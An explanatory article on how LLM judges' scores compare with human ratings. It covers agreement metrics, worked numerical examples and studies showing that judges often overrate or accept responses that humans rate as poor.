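# Why LLM judges and human raters disagree about response quality, and when judges overrate poor responses

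## What is an LLM judge, and how is its disagreement with human raters measured?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to answer or continue the text it receives. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score, label or compare responses, usually those of another model. Researchers and companies use judges to rank models on leaderboards, compare two versions of a model before a release, and monitor systems already in use. People could do the same work, but it would be slow and expensive. Older automatic measures are cheap, but most of them count the words a response shares with a reference answer, which is a poor guide to quality when a question has many good answers.

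An LLM judge can rank responses in nearly the same order as human raters and still give the poor ones scores that human raters would not give. Several of the most common measures of agreement cannot detect this problem.

### What a judge receives and returns

The judge prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) are still fairly representative of the basic design. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a user's question and two answers, A and B. The prompt instructs it to be impartial, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, write a short explanation, and end with a verdict of A, B or a tie. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives a single answer and ends with a number, here from 1 to 10. Other pointwise judges return a label, such as acceptable or unacceptable.

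Pairwise comparison needs many more judge calls as models are added, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. The order of the answers can also change the result. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases, and that of the early Claude model they tested in 24%. They therefore ran each comparison twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Pointwise scoring needs one call per response, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may drift when a newer model replaces the judge.

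Either form can include a reference answer, a correct or model answer that the judge sees alongside the response. This matters most for questions with right or wrong answers. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 graded a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt. It made this error in 6 trials when told to solve the problem itself before grading, and in 3 when it solved the problem in a separate call and was then given that solution as the reference.

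Instructions can also be much more detailed than a list of desirable qualities. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to grade answers to German law exams. The judge received the case, a reference solution and the answer, and scored the answer on ten dimensions, from the correctness of the result to terminology, worth 100 points in total. Fifty points is a pass, so the total serves as both a score and an accept-or-reject label.

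### What the judge is compared with

The human reference is the set of human ratings that a study compares its judge with. Usually several people rate each response and the researchers take the mean. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine annotators score each of 300 responses from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores. Nagl and colleagues averaged three blind reviews per solution. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, used more than 20 existing datasets, some rated by experts and some by crowd workers. Where the raters' original instructions survived, the researchers used them as the judge's prompt.

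Averaging human ratings cancels some of the quirks of individual raters, though people also disagree for reasons that averaging doesn't remove. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes a problem with comparing judges to the average. Studies often measure how well the judge agrees with the average human rating, then compare that with how well one human agrees with another. The average is less noisy than a single person's rating, so the judge has an easier test and can look "as good as a human" for that reason alone. One fairer method is to treat the judge as one more rater and compare it with each person in turn.

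### Why judges caught on

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, most of them graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models, GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 87% of the time. Agreement of over 80%, the same level as between humans, established LLM judges as credible, and people quickly adopted them.

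This comparison was like for like because it matched single votes with single votes. But the 85% excludes ties and covers only 859 of 1,343 votes. With ties included, agreement falls to 66%, compared with 63% between humans and 33% expected from guessing. Agreement also depends on which models are in the pool. GPT-4 and the humans agreed about 70% of the time on pairs of models of similar strength and nearly always on very unequal pairs, so including a few very weak models raises the average.

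A more important limit for the question of poor responses is that a preference between A and B doesn't show how good either one is. A judge could rate every response two points higher than people do and still agree with them on every pair.

### Ten responses, and what each measure makes of them

Suppose people have rated ten responses from 1 to 5 and a judge has scored the same ten. The average human ratings are whole numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

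| Response | Human rating | Judge score | Judge minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The judge gives no response a score below 3, but it never scores a response above one that the humans preferred. If we convert the scores into pairwise verdicts and drop every pair that the judge or the humans scored as a tie, as in the headline MT-Bench figure, the judge agrees with the humans on all 30 remaining pairs.

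**Percent agreement** is the number of identical ratings divided by the number of responses:

pₒ = (number of responses with j = h) / N

where h is the human rating, j the judge's score and N the number of responses. In the example it is 5/10, or 50%. Some studies also count near misses: *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with ratings from 1 to 5, reports the share of ratings that differ by at most one point, which here would be 70%. Neither figure shows which way the judge errs. Neither makes any allowance for luck, and luck can supply a lot of agreement when there are few labels or when one label is very common.

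**Cohen's kappa** subtracts the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₑ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each kept using every label as often as they do now. To calculate it, we multiply the share of responses to which the humans gave each label by the share to which the judge gave it, then add the products. The judge never uses 1 or 2, so only three labels contribute: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20. Kappa is then 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, which is mediocre on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This unweighted form of kappa treats a one-point disagreement the same as a four-point one. Like percent agreement, it also doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too harsh, so a judge that was too harsh on the same number of responses could get the same value.

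**Pearson correlation** measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(j − j̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(j − j̄)²]

The bars mark averages, 2.9 for the humans and 3.7 for the judge. The numerator is 10.7 and the two sums of squares are 22.9 and 6.1, so r = 10.7/√139.7 = 0.91. **Rank correlation** (Spearman's ρ) applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, with tied responses sharing their average rank. It is also 0.91 here. A correlation of 0.91 counts as very strong agreement on the usual verbal scales.

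The correlation formula subtracts each rater's own average and divides by each rater's own spread, so a judge's correlation doesn't fall if it rates every response two points too high or uses a narrower range of the scale. A judge that turned human ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 would have a correlation of exactly 1. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first filter, with a threshold of 0.80, and then compares the judge's kappa with the average of 0.801 between its human raters. The judge in the example would pass the filter, but its kappa would be less than half the human average.

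Computing the correlation among the poor responses alone does not help either. In the example, all three poor responses have the same human rating, so the correlation is undefined. In real data, ratings within a narrow band of quality vary little, so *M-GATE* treats agreement within such bands as uninformative.

**Mean signed difference** keeps the direction:

d = Σ(j − h) / N

A positive value means that the judge inflates scores, rating responses higher than the humans do on average. The value is +0.8 for all ten responses, +2.0 (half the length of the scale) for the three that the humans rated 1, and just under +0.3 for the other seven. The overall figure is correct but describes none of the responses very well, which is a reason to always split it by human rating.

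Errors in opposite directions also cancel in an average, which can hide large disagreements on individual responses. Across 45 law exam solutions, Nagl and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini's average score was 0.01 points below the human average on a 100-point scale, but its mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of each error, was 10.8 points. That error was not extreme by human standards, since the highest and lowest of the three human reviews of a solution differed by 23.9 points on average.

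**The share overrated** is the number of responses with j > h, divided by N. In the example, it is 50% overall and 100% among responses that humans rated 1 or 2. It does not measure how severe the overrating is, because a response overrated by one point counts as much as one overrated by four.

Often all that matters is whether a response passes. In that case, a cut-off converts the judge's and the human raters' ratings into accept or reject, and two rates describe how the judge's decisions compare with the human raters' decisions.

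True positive rate = responses that both accept / responses that humans accept

True negative rate = responses that both reject / responses that humans reject

With a cut-off of 3, the humans accept six responses and reject four. The judge accepts all ten, so its true positive rate is 6/6 and its true negative rate is 0/4. It misses every bad response despite a correlation of 0.91. Percent agreement on the decision is 60%, and kappa is 0. With a cut-off of 4 for both, the true positive rate stays at 100% and the true negative rate rises to 5/6, because the judge's errors are lower on the scale. The two rates can therefore be interpreted only alongside their cut-off, and they ignore how far a response's score is from it. The true negative rate is also unstable when the humans reject few responses, since with four rejections a single response changes it by 25 percentage points.

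Their advantage is that they do not depend on how many good responses the test set contains, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, stress. Take a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.8. If half of the responses are good, it agrees with the humans 85% of the time and its kappa is 0.70. If nine in ten are good, agreement rises to 89% and kappa falls to 0.53, though the judge has not changed at all. In one of their cases, with 1,000 responses of which about 8% broke a safety rule, plain accuracy favoured a judge that caught 57% of the violations over one that caught 76%. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, for choosing between judges. In the ten-response example it is 0.5 at the lower cut-off, what a coin would get. For the study of overrating the average gives away too much, though, since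 the true negative rate by itself answers the question of how many bad responses get through. (It also feeds into any pass rate that someone computes from the judge's labels.)

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, lists the measures that studies commonly report: raw agreement, kappa, accuracy, the F1 score (which ignores correctly rejected responses), win rate, and several correlations and reliability coefficients. None of these shows whether a judge rates responses too high or too low. The review found a median raw agreement of 0.83 over 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 over 10. A judge could reach these high values and still be consistently biased on the worst responses, particularly where such responses are rare. Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 judges, using kappa for labels and rank correlation for graded scores. GPT-4o averaged 0.28 on kappa and 0.50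 on rank correlation, with enormous variation between datasets. These results are good evidence that judges match human opinion unevenly, but they don't show whether judges' scores are too high.

### How much does 85% agreement prove?

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the most thorough test of MT-Bench-style validation. It tests 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. It also tests them on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.

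On MT-Bench, the judges' exact match with the human vote ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, while their kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between the two measures was at least 34 percentage points for every judge, old or new, and averaged 38.6. Norman and colleagues conclude that exact match badly overstates how well a judge can tell responses apart, and that a judge with "85% agreement" has a kappa of about 0.48.

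The conclusion is better supported than the explanation, which attributes the gap to chance agreement. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, so an exact match of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.78, well above 0.48. Much of the difference seems to come from ties. The exact-match figure excludes comparisons that the human voter called a tie, while kappa appears to cover all three labels. Under the same assumption of equally common labels, a kappa of 0.48 implies a raw agreement of about 65% with ties included, almost the same as the 66% for GPT-4 in 2023. So the judges agree well with people who saw a clear winner, but much less well when they must also recognise ties.

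The other two sets, JudgeBench and RewardBench, have in effect only two labels, so chance agreement is about one half and kappa is roughly twice the exact match rate, minus one. The gap between exact match and kappa is then about equal to the judge's error rate. The gap averaged 23.7 points on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench, close to what this formula predicts.

Some LLM judges often match human preferences but can barely tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B matched the human vote in 84.1% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 84.8%, so anyone choosing between them on that basis would take the cheaper one. On JudgeBench, where one response is right and the other wrong, Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%, with kappas of 0.28 and 0.88. GPT-4o, a very widely used judge, scored 66.7%. The tests date from March and April 2026 and were run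 with built-in reasoning off or close to it in the models that have it. The same models might do better with reasoning on, and stronger ones have appeared since.

Repeating the test does not expose the problem either. Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly stable verdicts across repeated runs (a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is the maximum), yet it had the strongest preference for one position of all 21 judges. Pointwise scores can likewise be stable but higher than human scores. Tiwari had LLaMA-3-8B score each of the 300 responses three times, all of them written by an instruction-tuned GPT-2, a very small model. The judge gave 97.3% of the responses the same score every time, but its scores averaged 23 points out of 100 above the human ones.

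## Do LLM judges overrate responses that humans rate as poor?

In most tests that look at good and bad responses separately, LLM judges accept or overrate a large share of the responses that people reject. The most detailed of these tests used small open models or models released between 2023 and 2025. For the strongest judges of late 2026, mainly averages are available, and an average doesn't show whether a judge overrates poor responses in particular. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, the second judge in Tiwari's test, scored responses 9.5 points out of 100 above the human reference on average, but it could have overrated everything a little or only the weak responses a lot.

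### Bad feedback that passes as good

The clearest figures come from programming lessons. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had language models repair each of 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and write feedback for the student. Human experts labelled every item of feedback from six of these models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They counted an item as valid if it pointed out a real mistake, suggested an improvement or merely explained the code, and as invalid if its advice was wrong or it referred to code the student had not written. The published counts add up to 5,973 items, of which 453 (about 7.5%) were invalid.

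Fourteen models then judged the feedback, among them GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge received the assignment, the student's program, the repaired version, the test results and the feedback. It had to list the student's mistakes and analyse each item before calling it valid or invalid.

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the good feedback (the true positive rate) but rejected less than 25% of the bad (the true negative rate).

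This barely shows in the plain agreement rate, because so little of the feedback was bad. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts on about 91% of the items, which is less than the 92.5% for a program that printed "valid" every time.

The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected 53.5% of the invalid items, the highest rate of the 14 judges. It also had the lowest true positive rate, 83.8%. At those rates it would agree with the experts on only about 82% of the items, so anyone choosing a judge by agreement would discard the one that caught the most invalid items. It would still be hard to use, because valid items outnumbered invalid ones by twelve to one, and roughly four in five of the items it rejected would have been valid.

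Was Gemini 2.5 Pro better at telling good feedback from bad, or just stricter? Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for the same question about people, offers a rough check. It assumes that a judge accepts any item whose apparent quality is above some threshold, and that apparent quality follows a normal curve, equally wide for good and bad items. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is then

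d′ = z(true positive rate) + z(true negative rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For a judge with rates of 96% and 25%, d′ is 1.75 − 0.67, or about 1.1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it is 0.99 + 0.09, which is also about 1.1. On this model, its higher true negative rate came from a stricter threshold and not from better discrimination.

The judges also tended to miss the same items. About a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 judges, and only 2% was caught by all 14. If each judge had independently missed 75% of the invalid items, all 14 would have missed fewer than 2% of them. Tiwari's two judges showed a similar pattern on a different task, where their scores correlated at 0.53 with each other but only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human reference. Shared errors like these limit how much a vote among judges can improve accuracy.

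Some of the overlap may come from errors in the expert labels. If the experts wrongly marked some valid items as invalid, every competent judge would "miss" those items. The prompt may also have contributed. It described the feedback as written by a teaching assistant, and the worked example printed with it has an item correctly labelled "valid". Either could make a judge more likely to accept an item. These cues probably don't explain most of the failure, but they are a reason not to assume that the 25% figure applies to LLM judges in general.

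### Up a grade or two

Accept-or-reject labels do not show how far up the scale a judge moves a poor response. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured this with search results from the 2019 and 2020 test sets of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search system evaluations. Human assessors had graded how well each passage answers a query as 0 (non-relevant), 1 (related), 2 (highly relevant) or 3 (perfectly relevant). Four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, judged the same passages twice, once on this four-grade scale and once as either relevant or non-relevant. For the binary judgments, human grades of 2 and 3 counted as relevant.

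The table shows the percentage of all passages each judge labelled higher or lower than the assessors did, for the 2019 set and then the 2020 set.

| Judge | Two labels: too high | Two labels: too low | Four grades: too high | Four grades: too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.8 / 44.8 | 3.7 / 1.7 | 61.8 / 66.5 | 8.4 / 5.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8 / 18.6 | 11.1 / 6.2 | 49.7 / 51.1 | 12.2 / 8.0 |
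| Mistral-7B | 21.5 / 22.3 | 7.5 / 4.4 | 54.2 / 55.1 | 10.5 / 7.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 20.6 / 23.4 | 6.1 / 2.8 | 47.0 / 44.6 | 10.3 / 6.6 |

On the four-grade scale, every judge overrated nearly half of the passages or more and underrated at most about one in eight. Some of this imbalance comes from the scale itself, because a judge cannot underrate a passage that the assessors graded 0, the lowest grade.

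The percentages in the table are shares of all passages. With two labels, a judge can overrate only a non-relevant passage, so the share of non-relevant passages that it labeled relevant is at least as large as the figure in the table. Gemma-3-4B labeled at least 45% of them relevant in the 2020 set, and Qwen-3-8B at least 23%.

Most of the errors on the four-grade scale were fairly small. The judges rarely gave a non-relevant passage the top grade, but they often called it related or highly relevant. Across all passages, their grades were on average 0.46 to 0.90 too high. If we assume that each underrated passage was one grade too low, the overrated ones were on average 1.2 to 1.5 grades too high. The harm depends on the cut-off for relevance. A passage that moves from 0 to 1 is still non-relevant by TREC's standard, while one that moves from 0 to 2 counts as a good search result.

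The judges' confidence did not help identify their errors. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the label it chose. On the 2019 set, Qwen-3-8B's confidence averaged 0.977 for passages it correctly accepted and 0.976 for passages it wrongly accepted. Gemma-3-4B was very slightly more confident in its wrong acceptances. For every judge, the gap was less than four percentage points.

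In a pairwise version of the test, Yu and colleagues sorted the passages for each query into best, acceptable and unacceptable. The judge picked the better of two passages from different groups, once in each order, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Between 24% and 45% of the comparisons ended in a tie, depending on the judge and the set. The judges picked the worse passage both times in only 4% to 10% of comparisons. When they gave a consistent verdict, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. Even when a best passage was compared with an unacceptable one, nearly a third of the comparisons were ties.

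These ties are weak evidence of overrating, though Yu and colleagues treat them as another form of it because the judge has put a bad passage level with a good one. A verdict that flips with the order shows that position outweighed quality, and the judge could equally have underrated the good passage. The pairwise results are evidence that the judge struggles to tell good passages from bad ones, while the evidence that it inflates ratings comes from the pointwise labels.

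All four judges were small models using variants of a single prompt, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about larger models. The judges may have seen the TREC labels during training, but that would have made them agree more with the assessors, so it can't explain the overrating. The wording of the passages probably explains some of it, since some of the judges graded a non-relevant passage higher when the query was inserted into it.

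### Partly wrong answers

Judges miss some kinds of bad response much more often than others. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested judges on a task that leaves little room for opinion. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and the judges marked each answer "correct" or "incorrect" using a list of reference answers. Human markers agreed with their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

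The researchers sorted the mistakes in 900 answers from a small Llama model by type, then checked how many of each type two of the best judges caught. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6%. They rejected only 33.9% and 23.3%, respectively, of under-specified answers, which gave only part of what was needed. For example, the paper counts "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" as an under-specified answer to a question about the five Tudor monarchs, because the reference answer has Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I. Many people would accept that answer, so some of these misses reflect strict marking rules as much as poor judging.

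Thakur and colleagues also estimated how often judges answer "correct" when guessing. Their model assumes that a judge reaches the right verdict in some cases and guesses in the rest, answering "correct" with probability P₊ regardless of whether the response is correct. A P₊ above 0.5 means the judge is lenient. P₊ was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B. Of the eight judges with published estimates, only JudgeLM 7B, a model trained specifically for judging, was below 0.5, at 0.19.

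The effect of this leniency depends on how often the judge is in doubt. Under the same model,

true negative rate = P_c + (1 − P_c)(1 − P₊)

GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87, which gives a true negative rate of 0.91. Llama-2 70B had a P_c of 0.66 and almost always said "correct" in the remaining cases, so its true negative rate was also about 0.66. Both rates are far higher than those for feedback on student programs, where the judges had no reference answer for the feedback and the errors were harder to spot. Some of the weaker judges accepted even nonsense answers. For example, Llama-2 70B marked a significant number of answers as correct that were only the word "Yes" or "Sure".

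Newer judges have trouble with partial credit too. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 224 real exam answers by high-school students. The judges had a reference solution showing how many points each step was worth, but they matched the expert's score exactly in only 26% to 38% of cases. Qwen 3.5 Plus was at least two points off in 26% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 29%, GPT-5.2 in 41% and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 49%. A second human marker, checking 50 of the answers, matched the first in 82% of cases and was never two points off.

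Those figures don't show whether the judges scored too high or too low, but Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that many of the errors were scores that were too high. Mao and colleagues reviewed the 64 answers on which it differed from the expert by two points or more. In 26 of them, the judge and the expert disagreed about how heavily to penalise a mistake, and the judge often gave credit for later work that depended on it. In another 20, the judge was too forgiving about gaps in the logic. The last 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

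In one case, a student made an error in the second line of a trigonometry problem and then worked with the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro gave 11, even though its explanation correctly identified the error and called it major. In another case, the expert gave a fragment of a proof 1 point and the judge gave it 7. Mao and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so they aren't typical of the 224 answers. The prompt also told the judges to focus on understanding rather than formatting, which might excuse some generosity about skipped steps but is less of an excuse for giving 11 points to work on the wrong function.

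An LLM judge can give nearly every response full marks when there is no right answer to check against. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with maths teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results, and trained human raters scored a sample of 60. On a 1-to-5 scale, the human averages for the five models ranged from 3.5 to 4.0, and the judge's ranged from 4.1 to 4.9. The judge's average was higher for every model, by a mean of 0.9 points.

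The most striking scores were for coherence, where the judge gave full marks to 59 of the 60 responses in the human-rated sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro often stopped mid-sentence, yet the judge gave it an average of 4.9 for coherence, while the human raters gave it 4.1 on a similar criterion. In two of the largest disagreements, the judge gave a perfect 5 for faithfulness to an interpretation that humans rated 2.2 on average, and a 5 for correctness to one they rated 2.4. But it gave only a 2 for faithfulness to two others that humans rated above 4, because it penalized anything the speaker had not literally said. The comparison is loose because the judge and the humans used different criteria, and only 12 responses per model had human ratings.

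### Languages other than English

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, found early signs that LLM judges overrate poor responses. They gathered more than 7,300 texts in nine languages from a writing application that ran on GPT-4. Three human raters scored each text, and GPT-4 served as the judge. The scale for naturalness, content quality and task completion ran from 0 to 2.

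GPT-4 gave a score of 2 in most cases, even when the human raters disagreed or gave lower scores. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the raters disagreed in about 26% of cases, and GPT-4 almost never gave a 0 or a 1 in them. Its agreement with the human majority was lowest in Japanese, at 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the Japanese raters' agreement with one another was 0.91. In English, GPT-4's agreement with the majority was 0.97 and the raters' agreement with one another was 0.98.

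This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the human raters liked most of the texts. As Hada and colleagues point out, GPT-4's high overall agreement could come from good judgement or just from a tendency to give high scores.

In a second experiment, Hada and colleagues made up for the shortage of bad texts by shuffling a tenth of the words in each text. They then asked GPT-4 to score the naturalness of each text again. For texts that the application had written from a short prompt, the score never fell in Chinese or Japanese. The researchers suggest that flexible word order in those languages might be one reason. That could make a few of the shuffled sentences acceptable, but hardly all of them.

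A later paper, *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), compares prompted judges' scores for content with the same meaning in different languages. The average score varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale depending on the language. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The comparison does not establish whether the Hindi scores are too high or the French ones too low, but either way, a pass mark that works in French would let through weaker responses in Hindi.

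### The strongest judges of 2026

Few studies report how current frontier judges score the responses that humans rate lowest. Several studies from the second half of 2026 use such judges but don't report these scores.

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) comes fairly close. It compares five judges with human subject experts and gives the average signed difference in percentage points:

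| Judge | Average difference from the experts |
|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | +6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.1 |

Most of the scoring criteria describe faults, so a judge that scores too generously is mainly overlooking faults. The four positive averages are therefore indirect evidence of overrating. They are small compared with the 23 points for Tiwari's LLaMA-3-8B judge, though the tasks and scales differ. Errors on single responses were larger, with an average absolute difference from the experts of about 10 points for GPT-5.4 and 11 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4's slightly negative average is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that the model overrates the worst answers.

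*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tests even newer judges (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) on code summaries and on commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to their changes. It separates items that human raters agreed on from items they disagreed on. This is a good way to find where a judge is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the judge is too generous.

By contrast, DeepSeek v4-Pro underrated the worst models and overrated the best in *EuroExec* (2026), which covers decisions that European executives face. Its scores were therefore more spread out than the human ones. These are averages for whole models, so the judge could still have overrated some individual responses from the worst models.

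Newer judges are better at recognising answers that are plainly wrong, as Claude Opus 4.6's large lead over GPT-4o on JudgeBench showed. Most of Jain and colleagues' judges accepted three-quarters of bad feedback, but that result may not hold for today's best models. However, JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the better of two responses, not how it scores a poor one. Gemini 3 Pro, a fairly recent judge, identified a serious error in an exam answer worth 2 points but barely lowered the score, giving it 11. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to publish the signed errors of current judges separately for each level of human score.

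## Is the error always upward, and how much of it is statistical?

Several recent LLM judges score below human raters on average, sometimes by a lot, so the error is not always upward. Some of the overrating of poor responses is also statistical. Human ratings contain error, so when a study selects the responses with the lowest human ratings, a second rater, human or LLM, will tend to score them higher. To measure the overrating that remains after accounting for this effect, we first have to separate three kinds of error that can look the same in an average.

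### Three ways to overrate a poor response

In a plot with human ratings on the horizontal axis and the judge's scores on the vertical axis, responses fall on the diagonal if the two scores match and above it if the judge overrates them.

A lenient judge scores everything too high, so its points form a band parallel to the diagonal and above it. A severe judge's band lies below. A judge that compresses the scale produces a flatter band that crosses the diagonal, with weak responses above it and strong ones below. A judge that misses particular errors puts most responses on the diagonal, but the bad responses whose errors it missed form a clump high above the left end.

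The table gives the average scores of three invented judges. The lenient one adds a point to every human rating, up to the maximum of 5. The compressing one halves each human rating's distance from 3. The third matches the human rating unless a response's only serious fault is a factual error, which it misses, so it gives the response a 4. Such responses make up half of those that humans rated 1 and a quarter of those they rated 2.

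| Human rating | Lenient judge | Compressing judge | Judge that misses factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

All three judges overrate the worst responses by an average of a point or more, so a study of only those responses could not tell the judges apart. Scores on the good responses distinguish the first two judges. For the third, even the full column of averages is misleading, because the judge gives every response that humans rated 1 either a 1 or a 4, never the average of 2.5. Only the individual points on the plot would show this.

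The three judges need different remedies. Subtracting a point would correct most of the lenient judge's scores, and stretching the scale would correct the compressing judge's. Neither would help with the third judge, because a response whose error it overlooked gets the same 4 as a good response.

Real judges show a mix of the three patterns. GPT-4 Turbo's marking of trivia answers was closest to the third, because it caught nearly every wrong name but missed most of the incomplete answers.

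### Twelve essay judges, eleven of them harsh

Exam boards have long measured how severe their human markers are. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) applied the same methods to 12 LLM judges and 2,377 student essays in two languages. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before data collection began, which left less room to choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

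The Portuguese part has 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Markers score them on five criteria, for a total of 0 to 1,000 points. The English part has 1,400 essays from four sets in ASAP, a public collection from 2012 in which two trained raters scored every essay independently. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, three of Amazon's Nova models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. Each judge scored every essay three times, except Sonnet 4, which became unavailable before the English part.

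On the Portuguese essays, only Llama 3.3 70B was lenient, averaging 30 points above the human scores. The other 11 judges were harsher than the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, averaging 189 points below. The gap between these two judges was 219 points, more than one full step on each of the five criteria. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a judge by correlation would not have revealed how much they differed in harshness.

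All 11 judges also scored lower than the trained raters on all four sets of English essays. The average gap ranged from 8% to 31% of the scale, depending on the set. The two human raters' averages never differed by more than 1% of the scale.

These figures may not be fixed properties of the models. The Portuguese scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of marks per essay and no record of who gave them. A different panel of markers might have put the zero point elsewhere, though this would not have changed the gaps between judges. The judges also had at most 100 tokens for their reply, which left no room to reason before scoring. Rewording the English instructions changed the order of the judges considerably, and even a version update could shift a model's severity.

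The judges scored the Portuguese essays about 88 points too low on average, but they overrated the weakest ones. Sunkavalli split the essays into fifths by their human score. The judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low.

This looks like compression, and it matches a familiar finding about machine marking. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) mentions earlier research in which machines marked weaker psychology essays more leniently than instructors did and stronger ones more harshly. But an unbiased judge could produce the same pattern.

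### Regression to the mean

Suppose a human and an LLM judge each rate eight responses, four with a true quality of 2 and four with a true quality of 4. Each rater is always off by one point, too high as often as too low, so neither is biased. Their errors are independent of each other.

| True quality | Human rating | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
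| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |

The two sets of scores have the same mean, 3, and the same spread, and their correlation is 0.5. The human rated two responses 1, and the judge gave them 1 and 3, an average of 2. Their true quality is 2, so the judge is right on average, but compared with the human it seems to overrate bad responses by a point. This happens because choosing the lowest human ratings selects the responses that the human underrated. The judge also seems to underrate good responses, because it gave an average of 4 to those that the human rated 5.

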